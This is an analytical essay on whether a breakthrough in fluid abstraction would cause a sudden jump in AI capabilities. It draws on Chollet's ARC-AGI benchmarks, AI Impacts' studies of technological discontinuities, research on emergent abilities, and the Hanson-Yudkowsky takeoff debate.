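# Would a breakthrough in fluid abstraction cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities?

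## What is the claim, and who holds which part of it?

Fluid abstraction is the ability to form a new concept or rule from a few examples and apply it to a problem unlike any seen before. People do this all the time, mostly without noticing. For example, a child who has watched two rounds of an unfamiliar card game can often join in the third. People have long disagreed about how far AI systems can do the same, and the dispute intensified after large language models, programs that learn by predicting text, began to do well at exams and office work.

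Some researchers make the missing-ingredient claim, which is that current AI systems owe most of their success to the amount of data they were trained on, and that they need one undiscovered mechanism to handle novelty as humans do. The jump claim adds that once somebody finds this mechanism, capabilities will rise abruptly across many fields, because AI systems will be able to learn any new skill easily. Someone can accept the first claim and still expect no jump, though people often conflate the two. The gradual view conflicts with both claims. It holds that the ability to handle novelty grows through many improvements, with useful weaker versions at each stage.

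### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Much of the vocabulary comes from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) criticized his field for measuring skill, which is how well a system performs a given task, regardless of how it came to do so. He wanted the field to measure skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how little a system needs to reach a given skill on a new task.

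In people, skill and the ability to learn new things go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who could learn chess could probably have learned many other things. We can't infer the same about a strong chess program, because its developers may have written the knowledge in by hand or trained it on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can, as Chollet put it, "buy" as much skill as they like.

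He turned the idea into a formula. Fix a level of skill, leave out the weighting terms, and a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system already knew that bears on the task, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty measures how far the test departs from the practice. It is zero when the simplest program that fits the practice cases also handles the test cases. Suppose two systems reach the same level at the same difficult game. Both started with 10 units of priors, but the first needed 90 units of experience and the second needed 990. The first system scores ten times as high, although watching them play would not reveal the difference.

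The formula counts only information. Chollet listed computation, time, energy and risk as other factors a definition might include. Computation matters a great deal for the jump claim, because a system could learn from three examples and still need a data center to do it. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is one sign of it. The jump claim can survive that doubt, because it needs efficient learning to have large effects, whether or not we call it intelligence.

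The psychologist Raymond Cattell made a similar distinction decades earlier. In his theory, crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and practiced procedures a person has built up, and fluid intelligence is the capacity to work out something unfamiliar on the spot. A person uses the first to recite multiplication tables and the second to find the rule behind a strange series of figures. The two are hard to separate in practice. A mathematician who knows a hundred theorems will find proofs that an equally quick beginner misses, so a poor result on a new problem can come from weak reasoning or from not knowing enough.

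### What a novelty test looks like

A novelty test is a benchmark whose tasks are built so that training on similar tasks helps little. Chollet's 2019 paper introduced one, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids (3.3 on average) in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second.

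In one of these puzzles, the input holds several small objects, some of them repeated, and the output holds just one. The solver isn't told the rule, but a person who compares the pairs sees that the output is always the object that appears most often. The solver then has to apply that rule to a grid with a new set of objects, choosing the size of the output and filling in every cell. An attempt fails if even one cell is wrong, though Chollet allowed three attempts. The puzzle requires no language or schooling, only what he called Core Knowledge, which includes the persistence of objects, small numbers, symmetry, and the difference between inside and outside. Every task has its own rule, and he kept 200 of the original 1,000 tasks private so that developers could not prepare for them.

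Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later set up the ARC Prize Foundation to run the series. Version 2, released in 2025, kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its tasks, up from 30 in the first version. Version 3, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions or stated goal. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. They score higher by using fewer actions, relative to people playing the same game for the first time.

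The "AGI" in the name stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. A system that knows very little could meet that definition.

### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the case for a jump runs as follows, with the gradual view's answer to each step.

1. One ingredient is missing. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, wrote that large-scale pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, "has plateaued on true generalization". Newer models reason at length before they answer, but according to *ARC-AGI-3* they do so dependably only in fields they already know well and where software can check the answer exactly. Defenders of the gradual view see several shortfalls here, in memory, exploration and planning for instance, each with its own remedy. It helps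 their case that people who agree something is missing disagree about what it is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has campaigned for years for symbolic world models, explicit internal descriptions of objects and rules. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI still needs "new ideas", in the plural, which is a weaker claim than one missing mechanism.

2. It arrives at once and not by degrees. On this view the mechanism resembles a mathematical proof, where nine tenths of the argument proves nothing. The gradual reply is that crude versions of most useful mechanisms already do some useful work, so that people build and sell them, and the finished version improves on something that was already fairly good. Recent history gives each side something. The foundation credits OpenAI's o1 and o3 models of late 2024 with the first "non-zero fluid intelligence" in systems based on language models. Then, in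 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, it called a later OpenAI model a "step-function change" while denying that it was AGI. Two partial advances about two years apart look to me​ more like large increments than like a single arrival.

3. It makes new skills cheap to acquire. At present, developers who want a model to master a new field often have to collect data and build automatic checkers for it, which is expensive. A system with the missing ingredient would pick up the work as a new employee does, from a little instruction and some practice. If the ingredient raises skill-acquisition efficiency far enough, this step is true almost by definition. The gradual view disputes the "far enough", and asks which cost has fallen. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels in version 3, and that run cost about $17,000.

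4. Cheap skills turn quickly into broad capability. Chollet himself went some way toward this in 2019. A program that solved ARC at human level, he suggested, could learn a wide range of everyday human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. His evidence was that people's scores on similar tests predict their success at cognitive tasks in general. He also called the suggestion highly speculative, and recalled that in 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell had hoped progress in chess would carry over to other abilities. The weak point is that the correlation comes from human beings, who all have much the same kind of brain. A machine might have the knack for puzzles without the rest. Defenders of the gradual view add that even a very quick learner needs access to customers, laboratories or records before it can do a job, and that some of the lessons take months to come in.

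5. Stored resources and AI-driven research amplify the gain. The stored resources form what the literature calls an overhang: a stock of computing power, data or knowledge that present methods cannot use well and a new method could use at once. Data centers that companies built for today's models could run the new kind of system within days of its discovery. And a system that can learn any skill can learn AI research, and so help to build its successor. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, would then be fast, perhaps a matter of months. On the gradual view, earlier systems will already have put most of those resources to use, and research will still have to wait for experiments.

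The idea that a single discovery might cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities is older than today's language models. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the possibility that AI was one leap of software insight away from an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. The philosopher David Thorstad replied that this restates the hypothesis without giving evidence for it, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his critique. His objection is fair but limited. An argument set out in steps is more useful than a bare possibility, because each step can fail separately.

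The argument needs every step except amplification, which affects only the size of the jump. If each of the other four steps has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. These numbers are illustrative and cover only this route to a jump. Capabilities could also jump for reasons unrelated to a missing ingredient.

### Where the main positions lie

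Two questions sort the positions: whether an ingredient is missing, and whether a jump would follow.

Chollet thinks AI is missing an ingredient, because scale alone will not produce general intelligence, but he doesn't expect a sudden jump, because he thinks a mind's surroundings limit what it can do. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects both a missing ingredient and a jump. He thinks somebody will find a fairly simple learning algorithm of the kind the human cortex uses, and that superintelligence will follow within about two years of a time when the new approach still looks irrelevant. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, rejects both ideas. He expects many improvements whose effects would show in the economy well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

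A sudden jump could also come from the amount of research that machines can do, even if present methods lack no essential ingredient. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. Naam (2026) had made the skeptic's case against this a day earlier in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*.

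| | Abrupt jump | No abrupt jump |
|---|---|---|
| One ingredient is missing | Byrnes | Chollet |
| No single ingredient is needed | The route through automated AI research | Christiano |

Chollet's "no" to the jump claim in the table is partly inferred from his argument about a related question. His best-known argument against sudden gains is a 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion, which addresses AI that improves itself rather than the discovery of a better way of learning. Crivello quotes the essay's summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, including the line "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". The "no" does fit Chollet's 2019 account of AI history as a slow climb from programs that could not generalize at all to programs that cope with new instances of a familiar task.

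After GPT-6 Astra's results on version 3, Chollet said that progress was running twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). This changes his timing, but a forecaster who expects AGI sooner may still expect to see it approach, because incremental progress can be fast.

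## What counts as a discontinuous jump, and how common are they?

Fast progress and a sudden jump can look alike on a chart, so testing for a jump requires a measure that distinguishes them. The best-known one comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of the history of technology by AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI. It measures the size of an advance by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level.

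AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by dividing the gain since the last record by the earlier yearly rate of progress on the same metric, then subtracting the years that actually passed. Suppose a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600, and five years later an invention took it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Without the subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of catching up would count as a discontinuity.

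The group calls a discontinuity substantial if it exceeds ten years and large if it exceeds a hundred. It calls one "robust" only when a researcher judges the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

### Fifty-seven years, or fewer than three

ARC-AGI-1 is a good test of the measure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and o3 scored 75.7% at the end of 2024. Progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4o averaged 1.25 points a year. At that rate, o3's 70.7-point gain over GPT-4o would have taken about 57 years, and subtracting the few months between the two models hardly changes the result. The jump counts as a substantial discontinuity but not a large one.

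This figure changes a lot with small differences in the earlier score when that score is near zero. With the same o3 result, the figure would have been 147 years if GPT-4o had scored 2%, and only 26 if it had scored 10%. If GPT-4o had scored 0%, the earlier rate of progress would have been zero, and dividing by it would have given no finite figure. AI Impacts leaves first steps up from zero out of its statistics because every metric starts at zero, so the first step would always count as infinitely many years.

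The scale's upper limit also distorts the figure. Going from GPT-4o's score to a perfect score would have counted as 76 years of progress, so no system could have produced a large discontinuity. After o3, only 24.3 points remained, or about 19 years at the old rate.

On a percentage scale, the step from 5% to 10% also counts the same as the step from 50% to 55%, although the first doubles the number of puzzles solved. A common alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, which stretches both ends of the scale. On this scale, 5% becomes −2.9, 50% becomes 0 and 75.7% becomes 1.1. A score of 0% has no finite value, so we have to guess how often GPT-3 would have succeeded on a much longer test. If it would have solved one puzzle in 200, the old trend gained about 0.59 a year, and o3's jump to 75.7% equals about seven years of progress at that rate.

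The choice of earlier trend matters even more. The 57-year figure comes from comparing o3 only with other GPT models. Among all systems, the best score was already 20% in 2020 and rose to 33% over the next four years, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Shortly before o3 appeared, entrants in the 2024 contest reached 53.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

| Earlier trend | Size of the o3 advance in percentage points | Size in log-odds |
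|---|---|---|
| GPT models, 0% to 5% | 57 years | 7 years, if GPT-3's true rate was 0.5% |
| Best system of any kind, 20% to 33% | 13 years | 11 years |
| Best system of any kind, 20% to 53.5% | 2.7 years | 2.6 years |

The lower rows are rough, because the contest entries and o3 faced different sets of hidden puzzles. The top row is arguably the most relevant to the jump claim, since people built the contest programs only to solve these puzzles. But it would be hard to call that discontinuity robust, because it rests on two earlier data points, the fewest AI Impacts will accept, and one of them is zero.

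### Smooth gains that look like jumps

A metric can also produce a jump by itself. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On many tasks, performance stayed flat as models grew and then rose sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that these jumps were often due to how the tasks were scored.

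They start from the fact that a language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. Suppose an answer needs L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. Then the whole answer is right with probability p^L. As models grow, p can rise gradually while p^L stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps. If three successive models have per-step success rates of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, they will complete a ten-step task 11%, 35% and 60% of the time. The second improvement in per-step success is half the size of the first but raises whole-task success by about as much. On a 50-step task, the same models would score roughly 0%, 0.5% and 8%, and a fourth with per-step success of 0.99 would score 61%. Someone who saw only the 50-step scores would probably suspect a breakthrough.

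To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family of models arithmetic problems and scored the same answers in two ways. When only a perfect answer counted, the ability to produce four or five correct digits seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted how many tokens were wrong, performance improved steadily with model size. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image models by inventing a strict pass mark. They concluded that some reported cases of emergence were products of the analysis, but they did not rule out real emergence.

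ARC-AGI-1 also gives no partial credit, since an answer with one wrong cell is marked wrong. Some of the rise in its scores could therefore come from steady gains in the accuracy of each step.

The obvious reply is that a nearly correct result is often of little use in practice. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, and the hurdle is a real obstacle. Wei, one of the researchers who had described emergence, argued similarly in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that if you ask for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is little use even though it is close to 38. He added that a smooth underlying measure would be most valuable if it let people predict when the sharp measure will rise,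 and that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculated how far such compounding can go in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish half the time is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would barely show up on a short test, therefore makes the longest feasible task ten times as long.

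The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that a model never corrects a mistake. In a test of these assumptions, models kept a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models that could see their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. When DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, it could not complete four steps in one go, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed over 100. So a single change of method can greatly improve whole-task performance, at least on an artificial bookkeeping exercise.

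Later experiments found abrupt changes that remain even under a continuous metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 paper, tracked models' performance on two exam-style benchmarks during training. Even when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right answer, they saw little improvement until its overall prediction error fell below a certain level.

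Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. They tested whether models trained on addition could add numbers longer than those in their training data. At many sizes, the runs split into successes and failures, with a clear gap between them even on a continuous metric. Below a minimum size no run succeeded, and above it the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size might therefore see a sudden jump when the probability of success had changed only slightly.

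Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied individual training runs, ten at each of five model sizes. In a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at unpredictable times, though earlier on average in larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

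So some skills do appear abruptly, but the skills in these experiments are narrow and the models are mostly small. If a large model learns thousands of such skills at different times, its overall performance will still rise smoothly. A broad jump would require many skills to depend on the same missing ability. The jump claim is that fluid abstraction is this ability, which experiments on repetition and addition can't test.

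### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, including bridges, books, explosives and chess programs. It found a substantial discontinuity in 20 of the trends and a large one in 15. After excluding cases where the earlier trend was unclear, it found large discontinuities in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), all caused by ten events.

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists several possible explanations. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, the US government spent a vast sum on the project, and a chain reaction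 doesn't work without a critical mass of material.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, took about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

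The flight is probably the more useful comparison for AI. Systems might get better at handling novelty for years before they are good enough to do a job unsupervised. Employers would experience that change as a jump, but anyone following tests of novelty would have some warning, just as anyone following the range of aircraft could have seen the crossing coming.

The average trend had large robust discontinuities at a rate of 0.1% a year, or about 1% a decade. The 32% figure is much higher because it covers each trend's whole recorded history, which sometimes runs to thousands of years. Both figures are loose upper bounds, since AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. But most of the discontinuities it found came after 1800, perhaps because progress sped up or records improved, so the average over all of history may understate the modern rate.

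These counts share a weakness with the ARC-AGI-1 calculation, because they depend on which trend is assumed. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that fits the naval records better. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. It supposes that a third of those might pass the stricter test of being large and robust, which would leave 8%.

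The investigation included only two trends in AI, and neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years. Ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was also only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend covered only two years. Two examples are weak evidence, and both predate today's language models.

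AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing reason to expect a large jump in AI much more than in other technologies, though the group considered the question open. One argument it rejected, which is close to the missing-ingredient claim, is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, so finding that algorithm would bring huge progress in one step. The group answered that people have invented many simple and valuable things, yet jumps have been rare. That is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that a method for learning almost anything would be like other inventions, which is part of the dispute.

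### Jumps in scores, capabilities and effects

A system's test scores, its abilities and its effects on the world can each jump without the others jumping.

Zhao and colleagues came across a clear case of the first. They partly reset a small language model 80 times, retrained each copy, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Some copies scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while others had learned it and scored 25% or more. Learning the format therefore adds about 25 points without any gain in knowledge.

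A jump in capability would have to show up across a range of tasks, including ones nobody had prepared for. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, does not meet that standard. For a 140-character message, it represented 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Effects on the world can lag further behind. Penicillin caused no discontinuity of more than ten years in US deaths from syphilis, partly because earlier treatments already worked and deaths were already falling. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make an explosion of a given size cheaper. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in product features, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 per trend in everything else. It seems to be much easier to make a sudden jump in one feature of a product than in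 what people want the product for.

A benchmark score looks more like a feature in this sense, so a steep rise on one novelty test is weak evidence for the jump claim unless broader measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rise with it. AI Impacts reasons similarly about effects: if AI suddenly acquired a trait that could transform the economy, the change should also appear in things people already measure, such as how much profit a company can make from given resources.

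Change can be very fast without being discontinuous. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that the length of software task the best models could finish half the time was doubling every seven months. At that pace, the tasks would become about 380 times as long in five years without any discontinuity, because each new model would perform roughly as the trend predicted. AI Impacts makes the same point about an intelligence explosion. If each improvement in AI makes the next one come slightly sooner, progress strictly never jumps, although the later stages might seem like a jump to people living through them.

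A discovery can change the rate of progress as well as cause a jump. In 1987 a newly discovered ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance, by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees Celsius a year, and afterward it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a real jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward, but the first surprising result would not show that the pace had changed. AI Impacts generally waits for two such results in a row before it treats a trend as having a new, faster rate.

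## Is one ingredient missing, or many?

AI Impacts doubted that a single simple algorithm would cause a jump, mainly because simple inventions have rarely caused one. People who believe in such an algorithm usually point to the human brain, which handles unfamiliar problems well and evolution produced from a fairly short set of instructions.

### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes, who expects both a missing ingredient and a jump, set out this argument at length in 2025. He thinks large language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence." Groups of humans have founded companies, invented science and gone to the moon without any outside intelligence assigning the tasks or putting the project back on track. He wrote that AI systems could do only pieces of such projects. Since humans can do the whole, he argues, some algorithm must be able to.

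Byrnes places that algorithm in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He takes the repetition as a sign that much the same learning procedure runs throughout the cortex, starting from random connections.

He argues that the procedure must be compact because only 25,000 genes have to specify the brain and the rest of the body. It must also be general, because human brains have changed little since the Stone Age, yet they have produced computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. Nobody has found it yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but these contradict each other and have produced only toy simulations. A complete and correct theory would give us a program that could do what people do.

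This is a good argument that better learning is possible, but a weaker one that the method behind it is simple. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to list, so most of the wiring must come from general rules and experience, as Byrnes says. But even if only 1% of the genome's capacity describes how the brain learns, that is still 60 million bits, or about as much text as 15 novels. Evolution could have fitted thousands of separately tuned tricks into that space, and engineers might have to rediscover them one at a time.

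Byrnes expects that once somebody understands the broad outline, the 100,000 or so existing papers on the details of the brain will supply whatever tricks are still needed. That might make the details easy to find, but he concedes that there may be a lot of them.

The missing piece may also lie outside the cortex, which depends on other regions such as the thalamus and basal ganglia. On one rival view, the cortex and a language model already do much the same job of building a large predictive model of the world. The missing piece would then be the machinery for choosing what to pursue and what to learn from, and developers could perhaps add it to a language model without starting again. AI Impacts also raised the possibility that deep learning is already the one algorithm and needs only more hardware and some adjustment.

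Comparisons of different designs haven't settled whether one ingredient is missing or many. Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and these roughly match it without clearly beating it. The choice of algorithm may matter little once you have a decent one, or all these networks may share a flaw because developers train them in much the same way.

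Another objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that long-overlooked breakthroughs are rare, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a prize doesn't guarantee a quick discovery, and that something hard to find can still turn out to be simple. He also expects language models to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines, while people look for the algorithm. If he is wrong, AI might help to find it sooner.

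### What the ingredient might be

Chollet has a more specific candidate for the missing ingredient, based on a distinction between two kinds of abstraction. In value-centric abstraction, a mind compares things by how close they are on continuous scales. An approximate match is enough, as when we recognize a friend's face from a new angle. In program-centric abstraction, it compares exact structures, because a procedure with one wrong step may be useless. For example, someone might notice that the procedure for sorting playing cards would also sort invoices.

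Neural networks are good at judging how similar things are. For exact procedures, programmers have long used search, in which the computer combines basic operations until it finds a program that fits the examples. But the number of combinations grows quickly. With 50 possible operations at each step, there are about 98 quadrillion ten-step programs. If a neural network could narrow the choice to three promising operations per step, only 59,049 would remain, and a laptop could try them all. Chollet thinks general intelligence needs this combination of neural networks to suggest programs and search to check them. In 2025 he and Knoop started a company, Ndea, to build such a system.

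This combination has already worked in Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo programs used a neural network to suggest moves and a search to see where they led. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stressed that a later version was much simpler than its predecessors, and that Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all humans in about two years. This progress did not require any AI to improve itself.

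Go is an unusually favorable case because it has exact rules and a definite winner. A computer can check a proposed program against the examples in a grid puzzle almost as easily, but it can't check a business plan that way. Go also suggests that Chollet's ingredient could arrive gradually, since both halves existed long before anyone combined them well, and early attempts to combine them can be poor. Chollet guessed that o3, the OpenAI model that did so well on ARC-AGI-1, used a neural network to guide its search through possible chains of reasoning. If he was right, developers have had a crude version of the ingredient since 2024.

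*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes an ingredient that a system either has or lacks. In the essay's hypothetical example, someone tells a language model that a made-up variable, "vulpnftj", equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj. The model answers 2, although it has presumably never seen the word. According to the essay, the model does this by filling in a ready-made template for variables. It has templates at every level, up to mathematical reasoning in general, but unlike a generally intelligent system, it can't make new ones. The essay compares this ability to Turing-completeness, since a machine can carry out any computation if it meets a few modest requirements, but not if it falls just short of them.

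The comparison has a serious weakness because skill-acquisition efficiency is a matter of degree, while Turing-completeness concerns what a machine could do with unlimited time and memory. By that standard, a 1980s home computer is as general as a data center. The essay itself allows that a new core of general intelligence might at first have little computing power and rarely be used, so the system's behavior would hardly change. Outside observers would also find it hard to tell whether a model had made a new template or filled in a very abstract old one.

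### Architecture or content?

The debate over whether one ingredient is missing or many is older than language models. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one small AI project could overtake the rest of the world within weeks. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Much of their disagreement was about architecture (the general organization of a mind) as opposed to content (what the mind knows).

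Yudkowsky expected a few powerful insights into architecture. *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011) lists his reasons. One is that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, which suggests a common cause. Another is that the invention of science brought progress in many fields at once. Hanson replies that science needed a large enough community of people in contact with each other, but no change to anyone's brain.

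His answer about correlated abilities is more surprising. Imagine that the mind has 100 separate modules whose quality varies independently from person to person, and that every test uses a random half of them. Any two tests will then share about 25 of their 50 modules. If all the modules count equally, scores on the two tests will correlate at about 0.5, even though there is no general ability. So people's scores on puzzles like Chollet's can predict their other abilities, as they do, even if there are many ingredients.

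Hanson's favorite historical case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, when it should have pulled far ahead of everyone else if a few key insights were enough. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he later argued that academic progress likewise isn't "lumpy" in any field, judging by how often papers are cited. Citations are a rough guide, though, since a paper's influence may have little to do with how much it improves a machine.

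Hanson agreed with the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that machines learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, counts Cyc as a point for Yudkowsky, who had thought it unpromising. But Hanson had also said that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. That describes the following decade well, and the article puts Hanson slightly ahead overall.

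I think language models show that Hanson and Yudkowsky were each half right. The models need an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected, but a fairly simple training procedure absorbs it from text, so nobody has to type it in. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff*, one of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect AI to be mostly "written in the code", and saw the same mistake in Cyc.

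Even with hindsight, people disagree about how many ideas went into GPT-4, so we should have little confidence in any count of the ones still missing. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one side cites a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. The other side replies that the transformer is a simple idea and that most of the later gains came from more computing power.

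Hanson later compared building broad intelligence to industrialization. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming might have pictured a blacksmith forging it alone, but it took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson thinks a broadly intelligent system will likewise need thousands of good modules. One reply is that people don't have to build the modules separately if one learning procedure can produce them all, since any improvement to the procedure would then improve every module. Today's models offer some support for both views. One training method teaches them translation, law and chemistry together, but companies still pay for large amounts of specialized data and practice problems to make them good at programming.

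### The argument from human evolution

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago, which is recent in life's history of almost four billion years. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts. Yet humans have language and science and dominate the planet, while chimpanzees live in a few shrinking forests. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes this as the usual evidence for a discontinuity in AI. If a small change to an ape's brain had such large effects, a small change to an AI system might too.

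Christiano replies that chimpanzees are useless at office work because evolution didn't select them for it. It selected them for surviving and breeding in their surroundings, and they are good at that. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the changing selection pressures argument. AI Impacts infers that someone who did select for human-like success could probably make a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like us, only somewhat less capable. AI developers select for usefulness from the start, so they should get the equivalent of that creature long before they build AI that matches humans.

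The speed of human evolution is also less remarkable if the pressure to be clever was increasing. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably was in his outline, *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but argues that the record still shows no sign of diminishing returns from improvements to the brain. If he is right, AI could keep improving well past the human level, but that doesn't require one missing mechanism.

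Hanson thinks the main human advantage was culture, which let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Language made it easier to pass on knowledge precisely, and free hands gave people more use for it. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he adds that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support.

A toy model shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose each generation invents 10 techniques from scratch, plus another 3 for every 100 it already knows. If it passes on 96% of the old techniques, the total will level off at 1,000. If it passes on 98%, the total will grow forever. A two-point improvement in teaching or memory is therefore enough to turn stagnation into continued growth, even though tests of individuals would show little difference.

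The timing fits this account fairly well. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. So if there was a sudden improvement in the brain, most of its effects took a very long time to appear.

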